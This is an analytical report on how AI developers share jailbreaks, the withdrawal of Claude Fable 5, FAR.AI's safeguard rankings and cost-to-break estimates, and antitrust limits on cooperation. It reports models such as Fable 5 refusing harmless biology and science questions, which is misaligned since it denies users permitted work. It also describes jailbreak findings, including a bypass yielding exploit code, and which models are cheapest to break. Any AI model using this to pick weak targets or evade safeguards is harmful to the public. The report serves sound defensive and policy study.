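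## The Frontier Model Forum's exchange of jailbreaks and test data

The law makes it hard for companies to share the images used to train CSAM classifiers, but they can share jailbreaks, and six large AI developers do so through the Frontier Model Forum. Each developer still builds its own safeguards, so a single faulty classifier or update cannot cause failures at all six. But if they train and test those safeguards on the same examples, the safeguards may miss the same attacks.

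### What the members agreed

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. At first the Forum passed on news informally. For example, it alerted researchers at other member firms to jailbreaks that Anthropic had published. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

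- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, including jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, and may include information about who is responsible.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological weapons.

Sharing is voluntary and covers only serious risks to national security and public safety. The Frontier Model Forum says the exchange is confidential and has safeguards to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which limits what competitors may do together.

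Members may use the material they receive only for safety and security. According to the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, they may generate synthetic training examples from it to close known gaps, build benchmarks and improve their defences against known attacks. They may also use it to write internal policies.

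Under this agreement, the members have exchanged their jailbreak collections and developed test data and practice documents on dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity. In February 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing with other leading AI developers, and in May it said it also wanted to host and distribute more safety tools. If one of those tools were a classifier, members could end up using the same filter as well as the same data.

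The main benefit of sharing is that all member firms can fix a weakness found at one of them. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel) points out that jailbreaks often work on several similar models, but people who find one often tell only one developer. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a handful of examples. The Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member firms, but gives no figures. Members' safeguards still differ in strength. In July 2026, FAR.AI's testers broke the safeguards of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300, while those of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held.

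### How separate classifiers could acquire the same gaps

Classifiers trained on the same jailbreaks can inherit the same gaps, and Forum members that also test on shared data will not notice those gaps. This is an inference from how classifiers learn, not an observed effect of the Forum's exchange. Bommasani and colleagues' results for models trained on the same records lend it some support, but the effect they found shrank as the training sets grew, and the Forum's members also have their own data.

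Suppose each of four developers has independently seen half of all kinds of jailbreak. Each developer's filter misses 1% of attacks of the kinds that developer has seen and 20% of the rest, or 10.5% overall. The filters' errors are otherwise independent. If the developers pool their examples, the pool covers 1 − 0.5⁴ = 93.75% of the kinds. They might then spend less on looking for new kinds, because their filters do well on the shared test. For the last column, suppose this reduced search makes the filters miss 30% of unfamiliar attacks instead of 20%.

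| Chance that a jailbreak gets through | No exchange | Exchange | Exchange and less research of their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a given developer | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0.028 |
| At one developer or more | 0.358 | 0.074 | 0.084 |
| At all four | 0.00012 | 0.00010 | 0.00051 |

In the middle column, the filters' failures have become correlated, but every figure is better than without the exchange. In the last column, each filter is still far better than before, but an attack is about four times as likely as before to get past all four. Joint failure becomes more likely than without the exchange if the filters miss more than 21% of unfamiliar attacks. The shared test would not reveal the problem, because it contains only familiar kinds of attack and would show a miss rate of 1%.

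The practice documents could have a similar effect on false alarms. If the members agree that a certain kind of question about toxins is unacceptable, their classifiers will learn to block it. All six companies would then refuse a toxicologist with a good reason to ask, and tests based on the same documents would count each refusal as correct.

Researchers would need attacks from outside the shared collection to find out whether the members' filters are converging. The security company Gray Swan has suitable material. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests 54 models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse and keeps the test items private. On the chemical test, an attack had a 1.4% chance of succeeding on the first attempt against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Those rates do not show how many attacks succeed against both models, so researchers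 would also need to know which attacks succeeded against each.

They could then compare pairs of Forum members with pairs that include an outsider, such as SpaceXAI or Moonshot. If sharing causes convergence, joint failures since 2025 should have risen more in member pairs than in mixed pairs, relative to what the developers' separate miss rates predict. The Forum could run a cleaner test by giving each member a different random selection of low-severity jailbreaks and later checking whether members that had trained on the same ones failed together more often.

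Common test data also make developers' results easier to compare. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues complained in *HELM Safety* (2024) that developers reported results on narrow, idiosyncratic sets of safety tests. A developer can use a shared test for comparison and still keep a private one to find new gaps.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a single reported jailbreak led to the withdrawal of a leading model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave a few partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded losing access at 9:59 p.m. Eastern Time that day.

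Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government feared hostile actors could get past the models' safeguards. It had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, another member of the Forum. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

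Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor. The company found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it reports that government testers also judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong before and after the repair.

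The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 from 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests, which the system passed to the older model Claude Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints from some users that Fable 5 now also refused basic biology questions.

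### How to grade a flaw that several models share

After the withdrawal, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Graders add up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack
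- how easily an attacker can find out about it

They may raise the resulting level if it seems too low, but may not lower it. The scale the Forum proposed in November has similar criteria: capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do gets the lowest level, whatever its other scores. The draft's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell today would rate zero because every scanner already detects it, though it would have been severe before anyone else knew of the flaw. If Anthropic's tests of other models are right, Amazon's finding might also have rated zero.

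This comparison could go wrong when the same jailbreak works on two equally strong models. Each developer might reason that an attacker could already get the same help from the other's model, and both would then give a dangerous jailbreak the lowest rating. To prevent this, graders should exclude from the comparison any help that an attacker can get only by using the same jailbreak on another model.

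None of the draft's four criteria counts how many developers a jailbreak affects, although graders could use their discretion to raise the level. 0DIN, a programme that rewards people for reporting AI flaws, does count them. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, its score is

10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30S + 0.30F),

where V is the share of developers affected, M the share of models, S the share of subjects the jailbreak can be adapted to, and F the average fidelity of the output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that works on three of five developers' models scores 6.95. With the other terms unchanged, it would score 5.95 if it affected one developer and 7.95 if it affected all five. But the formula has no term for what the attacker gains beyond existing tools, so a widespread but harmless jailbreak can score highly. A scale for shared flaws would need to measure both.

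### If the government withdrew several models

While Fable 5 was unavailable, its users could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. If the government withdrew every model that shared a flaw, users might have no comparable model to switch to. A company that paid for a second provider as a backup could lose access to both on the same day.

Withdrawing only some of the affected models would achieve little, because an attacker could use the others. The government would therefore have little choice but to withdraw all of them or none, and misjudging the flaw's severity would do far more harm than it did in June. It also could not recall models whose weights people had already downloaded. Some users, and probably some attackers, would move to those models, which can run without the developer's classifiers.

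The prospect of such a response could also weaken the Forum's exchange. The Forum's issue brief warns that companies share less when they fear penalties, and recommends that sharing information should not automatically require them to report it to a regulator. A developer that found a flaw in its own model might hesitate to warn rivals it suspected of having the same flaw if the warning could get all their models taken offline. Anthropic has since promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks. The government could make developers less reluctant to share by giving them a short deadline for repairs and withdrawing models at once only when a jailbreak gives attackers a large new capability. The gene synthesis companies had time to repair their common flaw before the public heard of it, but nobody was known to be exploiting that flaw.

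### Who can see and contest the shared data

Outsiders know which kinds of information the Forum's members exchange and what they may use it for, but not how many jailbreaks the collections contain, which companies contributed them or who labelled the prompts. In February 2026 the Forum said it hoped to reveal more about its dual-use resources later in the year. The Forum's *Publications* list, whose newest entry is dated 31 July, has no title that matches those resources. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish at least how much its members use the exchange.

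Secrecy makes sense for working jailbreaks, but less so for definitions of what to block. Anthropic has published detailed examples of the cybersecurity requests it blocks and invited criticism. The Forum could likewise publish its practice documents without the most sensitive prompts, so that toxicologists and security researchers could object before several companies adopted the same rule. It could give vetted researchers access to the withheld prompts, as IBBIS does with the rewritten toxin sequences.

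Outside researchers also have trouble reporting jailbreaks to every affected developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to do so. To report jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, researchers must join a programme at either company and sign a confidentiality agreement. It is unclear whether they may then warn a second developer about the same jailbreak. The company that receives the report may be able to share it through the Forum, but the researcher cannot check whether it has, and SpaceXAI is not a member. When Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, he received only an automated reply.

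Anthropic opened a more permissive programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the June withdrawal. Anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, report it to other affected developers and publish it at a time agreed with Anthropic.

Longpre, Appel and colleagues propose that researchers fill in a standard report that identifies the model, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send the report to every affected company, and developers would promise not to sue researchers who had followed the rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak, tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and publish figures on how long repairs took. The researcher could publish after a limited period for repairs. The software industry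 has had such a coordinator, CERT/CC, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Outside reports could make shared blind spots less likely, because outsiders may try attacks that no developer has thought of. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that the clearinghouse could host shared data for training classifiers, which would extend the risk of convergence beyond the Forum's members. The clearinghouse would also hold details of flaws that several companies had not yet fixed, so a leak from it could do more damage than a leak from any one company.

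These proposals focus on harmful requests that get past safeguards. A clearinghouse could also accept reports of legitimate requests that several models refuse. If specialists agreed that a request was harmless, the clearinghouse could ask every developer to add it to their tests. It could also ask the Forum to correct any shared example that had taught the classifiers to block the request.

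## FAR.AI's comparison of safeguards and the case for a common minimum

The Forum's members share jailbreaks with each other, but each company decides what to do with them, and some have much stronger safeguards than others. In July 2026 FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four leading models. It estimated that breaking the weakest would cost an attacker $58, while two others resisted every attack it tried. This gap is the strongest evidence for sharing safeguards, because an attacker can choose which model to use. But it supports a common minimum standard more clearly than a common filter.

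### What FAR.AI tested

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested each model with the same 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 at random from known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The attacks sought help with 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it got specific, usable help with at least three quarters of the requests in one of these five areas. The researchers then estimated how much someone with their software would spend, on average, to find one universal jailbreak by random search.

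| Model | Week of test | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 13 July | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 29 June | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 13 July | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 13 July | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

For hacking alone, the price for Grok 4.5 was $24. Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also resisted all the attacks. In biology, ten of the expert attacks worked on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3 and none worked on Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas Grok 4.5 was about as weak as Grok 4.3 or weaker.

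FAR.AI tested the models under nearly identical conditions, although it described them as identical. It first screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a lower reasoning setting than the other two, which should have made them easier to break. An automated grader scored the answers. People who checked 600 of them found that the grader had missed about 24% of the successful attacks and counted 2.3% of the failed ones as successful, so the totals for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

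### What it means that two models held

None of the 1,500 attacks worked reliably enough against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol to count as universal, but an attack that succeeded on half the requests in an area would not have counted. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If 0.3% of those combinations, or more than 300,000 attacks, were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time. The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit on what an attacker searching this way would probably have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

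FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which are expensive but can be particularly effective against well-defended models. It tested ordinary conversations, not agents working through long tasks. The graders checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether the instructions would work, so the test measures how strong the safeguards are, not how much a successful attacker would gain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in June, before Anthropic added the classifier that was running when FAR.AI tested the model.

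### Results from later models

Gray Swan's results of 17 and 18 November 2026 cover newer models from OpenAI and Google. The table gives the chance that an attack succeeds on the first attempt.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

In Gray Swan's public contest of 16 to 27 November, attackers broke GPT-6.1 Terra in 0.3% of attempts and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 11.4%, the lowest and highest rates among 24 models. Google's model is still weaker than OpenAI's on this test, though by much less than one might expect from FAR.AI's prices. The two measures aren't comparable, because Gray Swan counts occasional successes and FAR.AI doesn't.

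SpaceXAI may have caught up somewhat. In August, the security vendor F5 (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 had entered its ranking at the bottom and Fable 5 at the top. A later edition, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks Grok 4.7 High third with 93.31 points, behind the leader, Claude Sonnet 5, with 98.00. F5 uses its own set of attacks, so this result does not establish that Grok 4.7 would withstand FAR.AI's.

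### Why an attacker goes to the weakest developer

FAR.AI expects an attacker who is refused by one model to try several others until he gives up, attracts attention or finds one he can break. The protection Anthropic and OpenAI have built does little to stop him while Grok, a comparable model, costs $58 to break. If Anthropic made Fable 5 ten times harder to break, he would still use Grok. If SpaceXAI raised the cost of breaking Grok to $14,000, he would turn to Gemini, which costs $278 to break. He would face a serious obstacle on all four models only if Google also raised Gemini's cost to that level.

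The argument depends on the models with weaker safeguards being capable enough for the attacker's purpose, so FAR.AI refers to the weakest models that are both advanced and accessible. It infers that attackers switch models based on their incentives, not on records of what they did. But many people already use several AI models for ordinary work, so attackers probably do too.

FAR.AI named the models it tested, left the details of successful attacks out of the public version, and sent developers the full report before publication. Naming the weakest model puts pressure on its developer but also tells attackers which model to target. MLCommons withheld the names of the 39 systems it tested for its jailbreak benchmark, none of which it graded above "Good" for security. A company choosing a model can't use those results to avoid the worst one.

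### What the Minimal Standard requires

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the ranking. The standard covers attacks assembled from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. A developer meets it if its safeguards stop every known or easily discovered attack of this kind from reliably producing usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

FAR.AI set the level by looking at what developers already do. Every defence needed to meet the standard is publicly described, and several leading developers already use such defences in their products. Timm and colleagues recommend that a developer:

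- monitor the model's reasoning for signs that it is about to comply, even if the final answer disguises this
- train classifiers on the model's activations, as Anthropic does with its probe
- filter both requests and answers, taking the whole conversation into account
- train the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's
- test combinations of attacks as well as single techniques.

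These are methods, so each developer would have to build its own version, which takes time. Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the best safeguards to more than a year of work, starting with Anthropic's classifiers in May 2025 and OpenAI's layered defences that July.

Other evidence also suggests that effort matters more than the quality of the underlying model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every leading model it tested, but that the time needed for some had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Differences in the models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted jailbreaks, so a developer with a weaker model can still have strong safeguards.

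The standard is voluntary. According to the policy group ARI, no existing or proposed law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. A fixed minimum would also become outdated as models improve. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, says there is no agreed way to decide how much stronger safeguards should become as models grow more capable. FAR.AI plans to revise its standard, and version 1.0 deliberately leaves the adaptive attacks for later.

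A larger omission is that the standard does not account for false alarms. It lists attacks that a model should resist, so a developer could pass by refusing almost every question about biology. Fable 5, one of the two models that resisted the attacks, refuses many harmless science questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that it scored 93% on a test of graduate-level science when an older model answered the questions it refused, and 56% when refusals counted as failures. Those scores ranked it second and 94th, respectively.

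A better minimum would limit both answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests it answers, so a developer can't get a high score by having its model refuse everything. The index gives more weight to refusing harmful requests and for now covers only harms that almost everyone condemns.

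### A common requirement and a common tool

A common requirement sets a result that every developer must achieve, but developers can use different safeguards to achieve it. A common tool is the same filter running at every developer. Gray Swan's biological results for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon can illustrate the difference. Suppose Google had to match OpenAI's rate of 2.9%. It could build its own safeguards, which are assumed to fail independently of OpenAI's, or adopt OpenAI's so completely that both models failed on the same attacks.

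| Chance that one attack gets through | November's rates | Both at 2.9%, separate safeguards | Both at 2.9%, identical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| At one model or both | 8.9% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| At both models | 0.18% | 0.08% | 2.9% |

The requirement reduces both risks. The common tool protects better against an attacker who needs only one model, but it makes an attack about 16 times as likely to work on both models as it is at November's rates. If the separate safeguards share weaknesses, the middle column would be closer to the right-hand one.

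If the weak developer cannot build safeguards that reach 2.9%, it may realistically stay at 6.2% without a common tool. In that case, the tool is the better choice against this attacker under the break-even condition from the four-developer example. The developer would preserve some of the variety by adding the common filter to its own.

### When a standard becomes a monoculture

A requirement that allows many solutions can still lead most companies to the same one. Small developers that can't put in a year of work would look for a supplier whose filter already passes. If only one or two filters were certified, buying one would be the quickest way to comply, and over time companies would end up using the same tool. In child safety, OpenAI's guide for outside developers already lists only two suppliers of classifiers for new images.

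Developers' safeguards could also become alike without anyone buying anything, if developers tuned them to the test. FAR.AI's software can generate millions of attacks, and Timm and colleagues suggest using it to collect data for building safeguards as well as for testing them. As with the Forum's shared jailbreaks, developers that trained on those attacks could all do well on version 1.0 while sharing a weakness to techniques outside the 67. Magazine tests had a similar effect on antivirus companies, which copied one another's verdicts.

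The choice of tester matters too. Gray Swan's public contests supply attacks for its own benchmarks, and the company supported the list of risks that Artificial Analysis published with its index. Gray Swan's latest series of contests offers $300,000 for breaking leading companies' models, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Thousands of contestants are likely to try more varied attacks than one laboratory would, but if most developers relied on Gray Swan for both training data and certification, they would all miss the attacks its contestants missed.

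Certifiers could reduce this risk by keeping some attacks secret, replacing them regularly and using several independent testers. They could also test each layer separately. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that rarely refused requests for help evading gene synthesis screening when OpenAI's outer classifiers were switched off. With the classifiers on, it refused them all, so a test of the finished product would have missed the weakness. OpenAI supplied a corrected version before release. If several developers relied on the same outer filter and had equally weak models behind it, anyone who found a way past the filter could get harmful help from all of those models.

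Safeguards also change after a test. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) followed models from ten developers for a month, using 542 biology prompts written by specialists. Most results were stable, but in early November one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%, so a certificate issued in October would no longer have matched the model's behavior.

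### What the scores leave out about shared failures

Published scores give each model's failure rate but not whether two models fail on the same requests. At Gray Swan's November rates, the share of biological attacks that get past both GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon could be anything from zero to 2.9%. This overlap hardly matters to an attacker who tries both models, because his chance of getting past at least one is between 6.2% and 9.1%, mostly because of the weaker model. But anyone who wants to know whether the industry is becoming a monoculture needs to know the overlap.

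In FAR.AI's totals, 385 of the 500 expert attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These add up to 616, so at least 116 attacks must have worked on both models, though not necessarily in the same area. The true number could be as high as 231, and about 178 would be expected by chance if the two models' weaknesses were unrelated. Among the random attacks, about one would be expected to work on both models by chance, and at most 18 could have. Timm and colleagues also found that some techniques made attacks more successful on both models in every area, while the effect of others depended on the model and the area.

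FAR.AI recorded the result of each attack on each model, so it could publish how many attacks worked on both models in a given pair without describing the attacks. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have to count attacks that succeeded on only some requests, since neither model had a universal jailbreak. If FAR.AI published these counts with each new version of the standard, they would show whether developers' safeguards were becoming more alike as their scores improved.

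### Models that anyone can download

FAR.AI's ranking covers only models that developers run on their own servers, where they can add external filters. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without any external filter, leaving the model's training as the only safeguard. Davies reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

In May 2026 FAR.AI tested the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that attackers with little skill got past them 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, and that a public jailbreak for the previous version worked without changes. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken copy of the same model to write many of the harmful requests for its July comparison, because it needed a model that would not refuse.

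A minimum for closed models may therefore push some attackers towards open ones. How much protection it still provides depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. F5 found in August that open models were catching up in ability but not in security. Raising the price of getting past Grok's safeguards from $58 to $14,000 will not stop an attacker who can already get the help he wants from an open model.

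Companies that host open-weight models for customers can still run filters and could meet the same requirement as closed developers. For downloaded copies, a minimum would have to apply to the weights themselves, before release. For its index, Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models by running them locally without safety classifiers, as a determined attacker would. A developer could try to do better on such a test by strengthening the model's refusals or leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

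## Antitrust exemptions and a joint standards body for AI developers

FAR.AI can publish a minimum standard for safeguards, but it can't make developers meet it. They could agree among themselves to do so, but in the United States that agreement would come under antitrust law. In 2026 two senators proposed an antitrust exemption for AI security, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a joint standards body. The debate over these plans often conflates three things that rival developers might do: tell one another about attacks, agree on which requests to refuse, and agree to slow development. These differ greatly in their legal risk and in their effect on whether safeguards fail together.

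### What antitrust law lets rivals do

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. Public safety counts for little in that comparison. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is bad for the public.

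Telling a rival about a jailbreak has little to do with prices or output. In Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane of the Law Reform Institute presume that some exchange of this kind is already legal. An agreement to delay new models is much riskier because it resembles a limit on output, which courts may condemn without considering the companies' reasons. Agreements about refusals fall in between. A binding promise to turn away the same customers looks more like a boycott, while a common definition of harm that each company may apply or ignore looks like an ordinary industry standard. Courts usually judge such standards under the rule of reason.

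Even where the law probably permits cooperation, uncertainty can prevent it. A researcher who finds a flaw that may affect a competitor's model has to ask their own company's lawyers before sharing it, and the lawyers have to study the facts of the case. Schnabel and Crane argue that busy researchers often won't bother. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. Companies can ask either agency for an opinion on a particular plan, but the answer often takes months and doesn't bind private plaintiffs.

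Private lawsuits are a real concern for AI developers that coordinate. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea. *The Buist lawsuit* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that six days later a private plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow development.

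The best-documented case of antitrust law deterring cooperation between developers concerns distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to a bill summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Each American company sees only the accounts that attack its own service. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust law had made its members cautious even about discussing how to detect such attacks, and that they had not yet discussed how to stop them.

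But rivals have cooperated a lot on safety without a new law. The Forum's members exchange jailbreaks, the gene synthesis companies fixed their shared flaw confidentially, and Lantern's members tell each other about suspicious accounts. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing routes allow more coordination than the debate suggests. Schnabel and Crane call fear of antitrust law a central obstacle, partly because developers' employees say so off the record, but accept that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also contribute. Their institute supports the bill and advised its sponsors.

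### The Banks–Schiff bill

On 23 July 2026, Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the Senate. Bob Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, led a companion bill in the House.

The bill's list of covered risks includes help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; loss of human control over an AI system; and theft of models by hostile states. Companies could exchange information and "assistance" to deal with these risks. Assistance includes software, data and staff, so one developer could give another a safety classifier, the engineers to install it, or a collection of jailbreaks. Child sexual abuse material is not on the list, so the exemption would not apply to the area where developers already come closest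 to using a common filter.

Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI to reduce a covered risk. They would first have to notify the Justice Department in writing, naming the risk and the restriction, but would not need its approval or have to wait for a reply. The notice would stay secret, even if someone requested it under freedom of information law.

A company sued under antitrust law would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons. A company that received information would need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes. The exemption for exchanging information does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanging information about prices or costs. The bill does not apply these exclusions to agreements on delays and limits, although such an agreement could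 also keep out a competitor. For those agreements, the main protections are the notice and the burden of proof.

The bill does not mention agreements about which requests to refuse. Developers could argue that a common refusal rule limits the "use" of AI and so falls under the provision on delays and limits, which would require notice. They could instead call it assistance in mitigating a risk, which would not require notice but would expose them to accusations of boycotting customers.

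| What developers might do | Under current law | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tell one another about attacks | Probably legal in many cases, but uncertain | Exempt if almost entirely for security |
| Agree on which requests to refuse | Depends partly on how binding the agreement is | Unclear |
| Agree to delay or limit models | Possibly illegal whatever the reason | Exempt after notice to the Justice Department |

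The sponsors modelled the bill on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC had told companies that antitrust law was no obstacle to legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. Enough doubt remained that Congress put the protection into law the following year. That law was close to expiring in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

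Congress has moved slowly on the AI version. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th)*, 2026). Banks and Schiff had earlier tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Senate "ordered" their amendment "to lie on the table", which left it available for later consideration (Congressional Record, 13 July). The amendment would have let companies exchange information and assistance to coordinate a delay, whereas the later, broader bill also explicitly covers the agreement to delay. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year, before further negotiations. On 17 November the US Chamber of Commerce was still asking antitrust experts whether an exemption was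 needed.

### A standards body without a regulator

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves, and the AI industry would probably pay for most of it. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

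Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a joint standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). As of late September, nobody had said how it would enforce its rules. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

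They originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order did not win enough support within the administration. The Information reported that they then went ahead on their own. Without federal oversight, their plan lacks an important part of the FINRA model. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA, approves its rules and hears appeals from brokers FINRA punishes. American law also requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. A private AI authority would have no such supervision and no power to make developers join. SpaceXAI, whose model was the cheapest to break in FAR.AI's July test, could stay out.

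Antitrust law might also treat the authority less favourably than FINRA, since private companies would be setting rules for their own industry without a public agency approving the rules. Testing standards would probably be easy to defend if any developer could use them. A rule requiring members to hold back a model until it passed a test would look more like a limit on output.

### The objections and the replies

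Two Republican senators rejected any exemption on 15 September, at a hearing of the committee that had received the Banks–Schiff bill. Ted Cruz accused AI executives of using warnings of catastrophe to "lock in our monopoly status". Josh Hawley said he would never let three or four of the most powerful companies in history "collude together". Both remarks appear in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026), which reprints a Politico report.

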